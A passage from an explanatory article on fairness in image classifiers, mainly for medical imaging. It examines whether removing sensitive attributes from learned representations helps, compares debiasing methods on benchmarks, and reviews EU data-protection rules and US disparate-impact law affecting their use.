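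Even a perfect eraser of this kind could not pass every test, as He and colleagues proved. If the label and the attribute are related, a representation that is completely independent of the attribute but still useful for the task must reveal the attribute among people with the same label. The blind classifier that flags 200 people in each of the clinic's groups is an example. Its flags alone do not reveal group membership, but an ill patient without a flag must belong to group 1, and a healthy patient with a flag must belong to group 2.

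## When does removing the attribute help?

Removing a sensitive attribute can help when its link to the label exists only in the training data. A classifier that relies on such a link makes mistakes in use, and one without the attribute information can't rely on it. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, by a group based mainly at Imperial College London, states this idea as a theorem and tests it on medical images.

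### Three sources of bias

The Imperial researchers divide the features of an image into two sets. X_D contains the features that the disease causes, and X_A contains those that the sensitive attribute causes. In a photograph of a skin lesion, X_D would be the appearance of the lesion and X_A the colour of the surrounding skin. They call data unbiased if X_A provides no further information about the label Y to someone who already knows X_D:

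P(Y | X_D, X_A) = P(Y | X_D)

Data can break this rule in three ways. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) gives a medical example of each.

| Source of bias | What differs between groups | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | How the disease looks in the image | Referral policies differ, so patients in some places have an ultrasound scan at a later stage of the disease |
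| Prevalence | How common the disease is | Unequal access to healthcare links race to the disease |
| Annotation | How the same disease is labelled | Software extracts labels from radiology reports and is less accurate in some languages |

In each case, recognising a patient's group helps a classifier predict the recorded label. The images can't show whether the classifier should use this information, because a disease may be more common in one group for biological reasons or only because of how a hospital recruited its patients, and both explanations can fit the same training data. Jones and Glocker call this the "no fair lunch" problem. Every method of correcting bias depends on an assumption about where the bias came from, so someone with medical knowledge has to judge which explanation is right.

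### Effective and harmless removal

The Imperial researchers call removal effective if the standard network's representation contains information about the attribute in the training data and the blind network's contains none:

I_train(Z_standard; A) > I_train(Z_blind; A) = 0

They call it harmless if, in the test data, the blind representation contains as much information about the label as the whole image does:

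I_test(Z_blind; Y) = I_test(X_D, X_A; Y)

They proved that removal cannot be both effective and harmless if the training and test data have the same distribution. The proof has three steps:

1. If removal is effective, the standard network must have encoded information about the attribute. A well-trained network encodes only what helps it predict the label, so X_A must have helped. The training data are therefore biased.
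2. A blind representation can't use X_A, so it contains at most the label information in X_D. The whole image contains I(X_D; Y) + I(X_A; Y | X_D). Removal can be harmless only if the second term is zero, which means that the test data are unbiased.
3. Two data sets with the same distribution can't be biased in one case and unbiased in the other.

This result covers presentation bias and annotation bias, as well as the differences in prevalence that Zhao and Gordon's bound depends on. Unlike that bound, it does not give a minimum number of errors.

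The proof assumes that an image's features divide cleanly into X_D and X_A. It also makes the idealised assumption that standard training produces a network that encodes every useful feature and no useless ones. A network trained on too little data may pick up attribute information that doesn't help it. Removing that information could then act as regularisation, which restricts what a network can learn and often improves its results on new images. The researchers doubt that this matters much for large networks trained on large data sets.

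However, real networks seem to keep information that is useless for their task. Glocker and colleagues could predict patients' race even from the features of an untrained encoder. Removing such information might do no harm, but it would not make predictions fairer if the task head did not use it.

### When the bias disappears

The proof does not rule out that removal can help when the training data are biased and the test data are not. Suppose that, in both groups at the invented clinic, scans show a shadow in 80% of ill people and 20% of healthy people. As with the high score in the earlier calibration example, 63% of people with the shadow in group 1 are ill, but only 31% of those in group 2. The most accurate classifier that can recognise the groups therefore flags everyone with the shadow in group 1 and nobody in group 2.

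Now suppose the difference in prevalence was an accident of recruitment, and 30% of each group is ill among the patients the clinic will see. The table shows the errors among 2,000 patients, 1,000 from each group.

| | Classifier uses the shadow and the group | Classifier uses only the shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of 30% and 10%, as in training | 300 errors (15%) | 400 errors (20%) |
| Prevalence of 30% in both groups | 500 errors (25%) | 400 errors (20%) |

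Using the group improves accuracy while the difference lasts and reduces it afterwards, when the classifier misses all 300 ill people in group 2.

Training with an adversary won't necessarily produce the classifier in the right-hand column. Because the shadow is more common in group 1 in the training data, a marginal adversary would push the encoder to weaken it too, but an adversary given the true label would not. The Imperial researchers acknowledge that making a representation independent of the attribute does not guarantee that it preserves the signs of disease.

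### Testing removal with and without a shift

The researchers could not determine from theory whether removal helps after such a shift, so they ran experiments on two datasets of chest X-rays, two of skin images and one of retinal images. Pairing these datasets with sensitive attributes gave 11 combinations. They treated the original data as unbiased, then made three biased versions by changing the data for half of the ill patients in one group, such as women or people over 60. They blurred these patients' images to create presentation bias, deleted the patients to create prevalence bias, and relabelled them as healthy to create annotation bias.

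They trained networks on each of the four versions using standard training, an adversary aimed at marginal invariance, and a method aimed at class-conditional invariance. They ran each configuration five times, for 660 runs in total. The test data were always unbiased.

When the training data was unbiased, adversarial removal didn't clearly help for any pair, and accuracy in both groups stayed about the same or fell. When the training data was biased, removal helped most against presentation bias, where it could raise accuracy in the altered group. It helped little against prevalence or annotation bias.

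Removing group information may have helped with presentation bias because of the blur. Only ill members of the altered group had blurred images, so blur predicted both illness and group membership in training, but the test images weren't blurred. An adversary that penalises group information would make the encoder less likely to rely on blur. Deleting or relabelling patients adds no comparable feature to the images. The class-conditional method showed the same pattern, so the failures can't be due only to marginal adversaries weakening signs of disease.

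The results also depended on how easily a network could read the attribute from the images. Jones and Glocker list the AUROC of networks trained to predict each attribute:

| Images | Attribute | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Retina | Sex | 0.64 |
| Skin lesions | Sex | 0.72 |
| Skin lesions | Age | 0.80 |
| Retina | Age | 0.81 |
| Skin conditions | Skin type | 0.89 |
| Chest X-rays (two collections) | Age | 0.92 and 0.93 |
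| Chest X-rays (two collections) | Race | 0.94 and 0.95 |
| Chest X-rays (two collections) | Sex | 0.98 and 0.99 |

Averaged over the three sources of bias, when the attribute was easy to read from the images, removing it helped the altered group and left the other group's accuracy about the same. When the attribute was hard to read, removing it substantially reduced accuracy in both groups. The researchers suggest that in those images the features that reveal the attribute are more entangled with the signs of disease.

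Another experiment by Jones and Glocker suggests why removing the attribute can help more when it is easy to detect. They relabelled a quarter of the ill patients in one group as healthy and used standard training. Accuracy did not fall significantly for any pair with an AUROC below 0.9, but above that level it tended to fall for the mislabelled group. A network that can tell the groups apart can learn a separate rule for each, including a wrong one for the mislabelled group. Otherwise, it must apply one rule to everyone, and it learns that rule from data in which correct labels outnumber wrong ones.

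The bias in these experiments was a blur applied to half of the ill patients, and real biases are more complicated. The researchers set the adversary's weight so that the adversary did no better than guessing the larger group, but a newly trained probe might still detect the attribute. Developers can seldom repeat the test on real biases because it requires an unbiased data set, and anyone who had one could train on it instead.

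### Weaker encoding and smaller error gaps

The most favourable evidence for removal comes from *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, a 2024 study led by MIT researchers. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from Boston. The networks covered four diagnostic tasks, four attributes and six training methods, two of them adversarial, with 12 settings and three random starting points for each combination.

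The researchers measured how much more often a network wrongly declared patients healthy in one group than in another. With standard training, the gap between age groups was as large as 30 percentage points. They then probed the representations and found that networks with stronger encoding of an attribute tended to have larger gaps. They reported these correlations:

| Task | Attribute | Correlation between encoding and error gap |
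|---|---|---|
| Recognising a scan with no findings | Age | 0.82 |
| Recognising a scan with no findings | Sex and race combined | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart | Age | 0.81 |
| Fluid around the lungs | Race | 0.71 |
| Collapsed lung | Sex | 0.59 |

Adversarial removal narrowed the gaps between groups while keeping AUROC similar. In standard networks, the rate of missed enlarged hearts differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Some adversarial networks closed this gap. Some networks trained with GroupDRO, an attribute-aware method that concentrates training on the group with the worst results, also closed it, so a method designed to remove the attribute was not required.

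When recognising scans with no findings, networks with smaller error gaps had larger differences in calibration between groups. The researchers measured calibration error as the average distance between predicted risk and observed frequency in each group. The correlation between error gaps and calibration differences was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex, −0.64 for race and −0.45 for sex and race combined. The fairer networks also had lower average precision and F1 on this task and on detecting fluid around the lungs, even though AUROC had barely changed.

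### Fairness at new hospitals

The MIT researchers then tested the networks on X-rays from five other collections in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks with a high AUROC in Boston also tended to have a high AUROC elsewhere, but fairness carried over much less consistently. Across 16 combinations of task and attribute, the correlation between the error gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere ranged from −0.50 to 0.98. It was negative in five combinations and positive but below 0.5 in three more.

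In one example, a standard network for recognising scans with no findings was moved in the other direction, from a Stanford collection to Boston. At Stanford, it classified almost equal shares of ill women and ill men as healthy. In Boston, that share rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, which opened a gap of 3.2 points.

A developer who can't test at the new hospital has to choose a network using only the original data. The researchers compared eight ways of choosing across 42 combinations of external collection, task and attribute. They considered only networks with an acceptable AUROC, and measured how far the chosen network's fairness gap at the new site exceeded the smallest gap among those networks. On average, choosing the network that encoded the attribute least gave smaller gaps than choosing the one that had been fairest in Boston. Among the six training methods,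 adversarial removal aimed at marginal invariance gave the smallest average gap.

This result is useful to hospitals that buy software trained elsewhere, but it is less certain than the published P values (as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷) make it seem. A comparison of 42 settings could not produce values that small. They evidently come from 1,000 random resamples of the same settings, so they partly reflect the number of resamples. The result is also an average, so a network with weak encoding could still be unfair at a particular hospital.

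### Does weaker encoding cause fairness?

A correlation across networks doesn't prove that removing the attribute makes a network fairer, because training settings can affect both how strongly a network encodes the attribute and how large its fairness gaps are. A network trained briefly or under strong regularisation may encode less of everything and also have smaller gaps. The MIT researchers excluded networks with an AUROC below 0.7 from the correlations, which reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. Parikh and colleagues likewise suspect that incomplete removal acted as a regulariser in earlier studies with positive results.

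Askari and Golnari found a similar discrepancy when they studied privacy. Among the three encoders they compared, those that encoded demographics more strongly also leaked more about patients. Within each encoder, however, the patients whose demographics it encoded most strongly were no more vulnerable than the others. Three encoders are too few for firm conclusions, but the result illustrates how a pattern across networks may not hold within any of them.

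The mix of patients in a test set can also cause unequal errors, as Glocker and colleagues found when they resampled theirs. When the MIT researchers balanced their test set by age, race and disease prevalence, some gaps shrank but significant ones remained, so patient mix explains only part of the unfairness in their networks.

Changing the encoding directly gives better evidence of cause and effect. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, researchers from Google and University College London gave each network a second head that predicted age. They multiplied this head's gradient by one of 25 factors before it reached the encoder. Positive factors made the encoder learn more about age, and negative ones reversed the gradient, as in adversarial removal. They trained five networks for each factor, or 125 per experiment.

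Researchers created an age shortcut for detecting fluid around the lungs by dropping some older patients without fluid and some younger patients with it from the data. Weakening the age encoding then roughly halved the unfairness and slightly reduced the AUROC. When they balanced the ages instead, changing the encoding had no significant effect on fairness. Networks that encoded age about equally strongly had error rates that differed by 47% per decade of life on the biased data and by only 1.6% on the balanced data.

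The researchers also found a race shortcut in networks that detected an enlarged heart in CheXpert scans, and some networks that encoded race more weakly were fairer without losing AUROC. A skin classifier encoded age strongly and detected acne less often in older people, but changing the age encoding did not significantly change its fairness. Removing the attribute can therefore improve fairness when a shortcut causes the unfairness, and a developer can test for this before relying on removal.

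### Adversarial training with named concepts

Several recent papers report methods that improve fairness with a small loss of accuracy. One of them, *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (March 2026), uses classifiers that describe a picture before labelling it. A language model listed things associated with each of 200 activities in the imSitu dataset, such as a stove for frying. CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, then scored every picture for every listed item, and a simple classifier predicted the activity from these scores.

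Describing pictures by named concepts did little to hide gender. The researchers deleted the concepts most associated with gender, such as neckties and blouses, and retrained the classifier, but its bias did not fall. They suspect the classifier got the same information from the scores for the remaining concepts, which would be another case of redundant encoding.

Adversarial training worked better. The table shows bias amplification measured by leakage, as in the earlier COCO and imSitu experiments.

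| Classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Bias amplification before | Bias amplification after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, without concepts | 44.1% | 42.8% | 8.7 points | 7.2 points |
| Concepts, few connections | 41.5% | 40.1% | 8.2 points | 6.9 points |
| Concepts, only the highest scores | 43.4% | 42.7% | 7.8 points | 6.3 points |

The researchers report an accuracy loss of 0.7 to 1.3 points, although their figures for the second classifier imply a loss of about 1.5. Their main result, a 28% reduction in bias, comes from comparing the best debiased classifier with the ordinary one before adversarial training. About a third of that reduction came from keeping only each picture's highest concept scores, which requires no gender labels. The adversary received only the classifier's output, so the experiment does not show that the concept scores no longer contained gender information.

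### Adding noise to the attribute

*FairNVT* (Tang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) uses a pretrained vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, and leaves its weights unchanged. It adds two small trainable modules, one for the task and one for the sensitive attribute. The system adds random noise to the attribute module's output, joins the result to the task module's output, and passes both to the task head. A penalty on the demographic parity gap discourages the head from using any remaining attribute information.

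The table shows results for two CelebA tasks. The sensitive attribute is gender when predicting smiling and age when predicting big noses. The gaps are in percentage points.

| | Standard training | Parity penalty alone | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Smiling** | | | |
| Accuracy | 89.6% | 91.4% | 93.1% |
| Parity gap | 16.4 | 11.1 | 9.1 |
| Equalized-odds gap | 5.2 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| **Big nose** | | | |
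| Accuracy | 81.2% | 80.7% | 83.4% |
| Parity gap | 30.8 | 22.2 | 22.9 |
| Equalized-odds gap | 22.0 | 9.9 | 11.1 |

The full method was fairer and more accurate than standard training. But the parity penalty alone accounted for most of the gain in fairness, and it gave a smaller equalized-odds gap than the full method on both tasks. The other components mainly raised accuracy. All five fairness methods that Tang and colleagues tested on the smiling task were more accurate than standard training, so better tuning might have improved the standard network too. Tan and colleagues' benchmark showed how much tuning can matter.

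The noise also hid less information about gender than it appeared to. A newly trained network predicted gender from the combined representation with only 52.1% accuracy. Yet the task module's output, which is part of that representation, was enough to predict gender with 68.3% accuracy. A network that ignored the noisy part would have done at least that well, so the lower figure reflects a weak probe. Averaging also reduces the noise, because independent random errors cancel out. When Tang and colleagues averaged 50 noisy versions of the attribute module's output for each picture, accuracy at predicting gender rose to 92.5%. The method may suit a developer who needs fairer predictions, but anyone who can query the representation repeatedly could recover the attribute.

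### Distorting the images

Image augmentation, which randomly alters training images, can hide cues to an attribute without needing labels for that attribute. Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, rotated chest X-rays by up to 90 degrees and slanted, shrank and warped them. Networks trained to predict race from the distorted images had an AUROC of 0.83 for Black patients, down from 0.95. The AUROC for predicting sex fell only from 0.992 to 0.986.

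They then trained networks to detect ten findings, such as fluid in the lungs, and compared error rates between groups.

| Attribute | Average difference in error rate, original images | Distorted images | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 5.5 points | 5.2 points | −5% |
| Age | 20.8 points | 17.9 points | −14% |
| Sex | 2.7 points | 2.1 points | −22% |

The AUROC for the findings fell from 0.744 to 0.724. Some other differences between groups grew, including the AUROC gap between age groups, which rose from 0.114 to 0.125. The confidence intervals were wide. For the age difference in error rates, they ran from −6 to 48 points with the original images and −4 to 40 points with the distorted ones.

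The results also don't fit well with the idea that hiding the attribute produced the improvement. Race became much harder to predict, but the racial difference in error rates hardly changed. The largest relative improvement was for sex, which remained almost perfectly predictable. Augmentation is a standard way to help networks generalise, which could explain the modest gains at least as well as the removal of demographic cues.

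## What are the alternatives, and does the law allow them?

Wang, Kuo and colleagues randomly distorted the chest X-rays they used for training, a method that requires no attribute labels. Other methods require the labels during training, and some require each person's group when making a prediction. Developers may not have these labels, and the law restricts both collecting sensitive data and treating people differently by group.

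### When each method needs the attribute

RandAugment is a common form of data augmentation that makes a few randomly chosen changes to each training image, such as rotating it, shifting it or adjusting its brightness. It does not need the sensitive attribute for training, and any gain in fairness is a side effect.

Several methods need the attribute only during training. One is resampling, such as the oversampling tested on CIFAR-10S. Worst-group training, or GroupDRO, weights each group and raises the weight of groups with a higher loss. If the loss is 0.6 for women and 0.2 for men, the women's weight grows, and the next updates mostly reduce errors on women. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) trains a network normally, freezes the encoder, and retrains only the last layer on a set with groups of equal size. Another is domain-independent training, which adds up the scores of separate heads.

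The same is true of adversarial debiasing, so a developer who wants a blind classifier still has to collect sensitive data.

To use a separate classifier or threshold for each group, the user must know each person's group at prediction time or infer it from the image, as the two-headed network did with gender.

### Different thresholds for the clinic's two groups

Suppose a classifier gives each of the clinic's patients a risk score, and the scores are well calibrated in both groups.

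| Risk score | Group 1, ill | Group 1, healthy | Group 2, ill | Group 2, healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 240 | 60 | 60 | 15 |
| 40% | 40 | 60 | 20 | 30 |
| Under 10% | 20 | 580 | 20 | 855 |

If the clinic flags everyone with a score above 50%, it finds 80% of the ill people in group 1 but only 60% of those in group 2. It could lower the threshold to 30% for group 2 alone, or for everyone.

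| Threshold | Ill people found, group 1 | Ill people found, group 2 | False alarms, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for both groups | 80% | 60% | 75 |
| 50% for group 1, 30% for group 2 | 80% | 80% | 105 |
| 30% for both groups | 93% | 80% | 165 |

With group-specific thresholds, the classifier detects 20 more ill people in group 2 but also produces 30 more false alarms in that group. Nothing changes for group 1. The thresholds equalize the true-positive rates without levelling down, but they don't fully satisfy equalized odds because the false-positive rates still differ, at 9% and 5%.

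However, a patient in group 2 with a 40% risk now gets a follow-up test, while a patient in group 1 with the same risk does not. A 30% threshold for everyone avoids this and does not require the sensitive attribute. It leaves a gap of 13 points instead of 20 and finds more ill people in both groups, but the clinic has to pay for 90 more unnecessary tests than it did originally.

### Which methods do no harm?

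In February 2026, Tan and colleagues published NH-Fair, a benchmark that compares 13 methods against standard training on seven image data sets. CelebA, UTKFace and FairFace contain faces, and Facet contains photographs of people. HAM10000 and Fitzpatrick17k contain images of skin conditions. Waterbirds shows water birds and land birds against backgrounds of water or land, and the background stands in for a sensitive attribute.

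To build a strong baseline, the researchers first trained standard networks with many settings and noted the best accuracy any of them reached for each group. They then chose the network whose two accuracies came closest to that pair. Suppose the best values are 90% for one group and 86% for the other. A network with 90% and 82% is 4 points away, while one with 88% and 85% is 2.2 points away, so they would choose the second. The whole benchmark took over 10,000 hours on A100 chips.

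A method passes the no-harm test if, for every group a,

R_a(method) ≤ R_a(baseline)

where R_a is the risk for group a, such as its error rate. The researchers tuned each method separately, looked for a version that passed on a set of validation images, and then repeated the test on new images. The table shows how often nine of the methods passed on the new images.

| Method | When it needs the attribute | Data sets passed, out of seven |
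|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | Never | 7 |
| Contrastive learning (FSCL) | Training | 4 |
| Bias mimicking | Training | 3 |
| Adversarial (LAFTR) | Training | 3 |
| Resampling | Training | 2 |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | Training | 2 |
| Worst-group training (GroupDRO) | Training | 1 |
| Separate classifiers | Training and prediction | 1 |
| Fairness penalty (GapReg) | Training | 0 |

The other four methods passed on three data sets at most. FSCL, the best of the methods designed for fairness, trains the encoder to give pictures with the same label similar representations, regardless of group. The fairness penalty made both groups worse off on five data sets, a result called levelling down. Last-layer retraining passed on the validation images of all seven data sets but on new images from only two, so a developer should not rely on a no-harm test that uses the images the method was tuned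 on.

RandAugment was the only method that passed everywhere. The next table compares it with standard training and with LAFTR, the adversarial method of Madras and colleagues. The first three numeric columns show accuracy, or AUROC times 100 for the two skin collections. The last three show the difference between the groups, in points.

| Data set (attribute) | Standard | RandAugment | LAFTR | Gap, standard | Gap, RandAugment | Gap, LAFTR |
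|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (gender) | 86.57 | 86.72 | 86.55 | 6.76 | 6.80 | 6.93 |
| UTKFace (race) | 92.75 | 93.19 | 93.17 | 2.26 | 2.34 | 2.61 |
| FairFace (gender) | 66.76 | 68.37 | 66.44 | 0.87 | 1.44 | 1.76 |
| Facet (gender) | 67.55 | 67.83 | 70.74 | 4.31 | 3.78 | 2.82 |
| HAM10000 (age) | 88.35 | 89.09 | 86.71 | 4.11 | 4.99 | 6.18 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin type) | 89.74 | 91.29 | 90.95 | 2.92 | 2.51 | 2.87 |
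| Waterbirds | 85.63 | 86.09 | 85.72 | 2.87 | 3.14 | 3.56 |

RandAugment improved results for the worse-off group on six data sets and left them unchanged on HAM10000. The gap between the groups' results widened on five data sets because the better-off group gained more, though the demographic parity gap narrowed on five. RandAugment is therefore a good way to improve a classifier without harming either group, but these results are weaker evidence that it makes groups more equal.

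The RandAugment approach also made some use of attribute labels, because Tan and colleagues chose among the networks by each group's accuracy, as they did for the baseline. Without attribute labels, a developer could train such a network but could not check whether it had harmed a group.

### Mixed results for blindness and for awareness

LAFTR did better here than the adversarial classifiers did on CIFAR-10S. It nearly matched standard training on CelebA, and it was the most accurate method on Facet, where it raised the worse-off group from 64.3% to 68.6%. But on HAM10000 it made both age groups worse off and widened the gap between them. On CelebA, FairFace and Waterbirds, the better-off group gained and the worse-off group lost, each by less than a point.

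The HAM10000 result also depends on the measure. LAFTR cut the demographic parity gap from 18.5 to 9.0 points and the equalized-odds gap from 13.2 to 6.7. A developer who looked only at those gaps would have called LAFTR a success, although the classifier had become worse at ranking malignant lesions above benign ones in both age groups.

OxonFair, a toolkit that adjusts a classifier's decisions after training, brought both of these gaps below one point on HAM10000. This result is probably less useful than it sounds, because if prevalence differs between the age groups, decisions with both gaps this small must carry very little information about who is ill, as in the clinic. The AUROC stayed at 88.5, but AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so it would not show this problem.

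Using the attribute openly did not always work well either. Separate classifiers were only 74.6% accurate on Waterbirds, compared with 85.6% for standard training, and the gap between backgrounds grew from 2.9 to 20.4 points. This is probably because each classifier trained on one background and saw few of the birds that seldom appear there, just as the colour head on CIFAR-10S saw few examples of some classes. Last-layer retraining, which also uses the attribute, reached 89.8% on the same data.

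Tan and colleagues also tested large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, without training them further for these tasks. The largest Gemma 3 model predicted gender on UTKFace with 97.3% accuracy and a gap between racial groups of 0.9 points, better on both measures than any specially trained network. But Llama 4 Scout had a gap of 7.6 points when recognising wavy hair in CelebA. Larger models were not reliably fairer. In the LLaVA-1.6 family, the average gap grew from 3.9 points in the smallest model to 7.3 in the largest. These models date from 2024 or 2025, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

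### Collecting attribute labels in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally forbids organisations to process "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories include ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. A developer therefore needs an exception to train an adversary on ethnicity labels, while labels for sex or age fall under the GDPR's ordinary rules. Patients' diagnoses are health data, so processing them requires an exception whichever attribute the adversary is trained on.

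The GDPR generally prohibits processing special-category data, but Article 10(5) of the 2024 AI Act let providers of high-risk AI systems (the companies that develop them) process it when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias (IAPP, *EU AI Act*). In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* replaced that paragraph with a broader Article 4a. The change took effect on 27 July, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

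Article 4a keeps the standard of strict necessity and sets six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
2. The provider limits reuse of the data technically and protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the provider controls and documents that access.
4. No other party receives the data or can access it.
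5. The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
6. The provider's records explain why it needed this data and why other data would not have been enough.

The new article extends this permission to providers of other AI systems and models, and to deployers, the organisations that use AI systems. A hospital that did not build its X-ray classifier can now rely on this permission to check the classifier for bias. The article explicitly creates no duty for these additional organisations to look for bias, although providers of high-risk systems do have such a duty.

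Article 4a adds to the GDPR, so organisations must meet the six conditions as well as the GDPR's own requirements. The amendment's preamble describes bias correction as a substantial public interest, which is one of the GDPR's grounds for an exception.

The extended permission also began earlier than the duties it supports. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists it as applicable from 2 February 2025, while Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment postponed many obligations for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. Providers can therefore process the data now to prepare for the later deadlines.

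Training an adversary, resampling and worst-group training can all count as correcting bias under Article 4a, but a regulator could ask whether they are strictly necessary if augmentation works just as well. The first condition does not settle this, because it mentions only other data, not other methods. Group-specific thresholds fit the article less well because they require knowing every new patient's group, while the fifth condition requires deleting the sensitive data once the bias is corrected. Article 4a permits only the processing of data, so whether a clinic may then treat two groups differently depends on EU and national equality law.

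IAPP reported that in mid-2026 the European Commission and the European Data Protection Board were preparing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together, including on bias detection. As of July, a separate proposal to amend the GDPR still had to pass through the EU's legislative process, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact in the United States

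US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that harms one group more than another without sufficient justification. A classifier that receives only pixels looks neutral but could still have a disparate impact. The X-ray software that overlooked illness in Black and female patients might be an example.

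The courts developed both ideas mainly under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment. Title VII would apply to an image classifier that scored video interviews, for example, but not to one that diagnosed patients. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high-school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers at a higher rate than white workers, and neither was closely related to doing the job well.

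Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. A case now has three steps:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

A benchmark such as NH-Fair could matter at the third step. If augmentation made a hiring classifier more accurate for every group and narrowed the difference in hiring rates, a rejected applicant could cite augmentation as an alternative that the employer should have used.

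### Federal agencies withdraw from disparate impact

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact rules. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to give such enforcement low priority. The order also asked the Attorney General to determine whether federal law overrides state laws that use the disparate-impact standard, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money.

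The change most relevant to medical imaging came on 24 July 2026, when the Department of Health and Human Services removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations. LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people, reports that the department issued the rule without asking for public comment and that it took effect immediately. Patients had depended on the department to enforce the disparate-impact regulations because the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals can't sue to enforce them. Title VI still forbids intentional discrimination, and other federal laws cover sex and age discrimination in health care.

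Other agencies made similar changes in 2026:

- The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ended its use of disparate impact in credit cases in a rule of April, as Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reported. CUNA Strategic Services' *The Federal Government Has Rolled Back Fair Lending Enforcement* notes that opponents have challenged the rule in court.
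- The Transportation Department rescinded its provisions in June, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026).
- The Education Department followed in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).
- The Federal Trade Commission gave up such cases in August, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

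For employment, the main document is *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (9 June 2026), an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch. It concludes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) guidelines are unconstitutional because they hold employers liable for unequal effects regardless of likely intent, which pushes employers towards decisions based on race. Under the opinion's reading, disparate-impact liability should cover only practices that strongly suggest intentional discrimination, and an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose.

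Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, takes the opposite view in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She argues that disparate impact is one of the few existing tools for holding employers accountable for automated hiring. Intent is hard to prove because employers often can't explain why such a system rejected someone. But the older legal question of whether a test measures what the job requires also applies to software.

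The opinion does not amend Title VII, and it leaves private lawsuits and state-law claims in place, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). It also does not bind the courts. By October, the EEOC had asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw its guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

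### Does it matter when a developer uses the attribute?

Using race or sex in the decision itself carries the clearest legal risk. Since 1991, Title VII has expressly forbidden employers to adjust test scores or use different cutoff scores based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. So an employer could not copy the clinic's group-specific thresholds, even to find more good candidates in a disadvantaged group.

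Title VII has no such ban for medical tests. But if the clinic's two groups were racial groups and the clinic received federal money, Title VI would apply. It forbids any racial classification that would violate the Constitution if a government used it. Courts apply strict scrutiny to such classifications, so the clinic would need a compelling reason and no workable alternative. The lack of an alternative would be hard to show, because the clinic could use the single threshold of 30% for everyone.

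The law is less clear when a developer uses race only in training. The leading case is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam, found that white candidates had done better than others, and discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a lawsuit. But the Court added that Title VII does not stop an employer from considering, before it gives a test, how to design it to give everyone a fair opportunity.

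Training a classifier resembles designing a test, because the developer finishes the classifier before anyone applies and it scores every applicant by the same rule. If the law treats training as test design, Title VII would allow resampling, worst-group training and adversarial debiasing.

The Office of Legal Counsel takes a stricter view in its opinion, which states that even race-neutral actions are intentional discrimination when their purpose is to alter racial balance. An employer that used adversarial training to equalize hiring rates between racial groups would have that purpose, even though the finished classifier never received anyone's race. The same reasoning might apply to an employer that tested two ordinary classifiers and chose one because it hired more Black applicants. Measuring error rates by race without acting on them seems safer because it doesn't change how anyone is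 treated.

A developer's purpose may therefore matter more than the method. Removing a shortcut to reduce a classifier's errors is easier to defend than equalizing the groups' rates of positive predictions. Augmentation is easier still to defend, because it treats every training image alike and improves accuracy. But neither Title VII nor the *Ricci* decision mentions the training of algorithms, and the courts have not settled which of the two readings applies to it.
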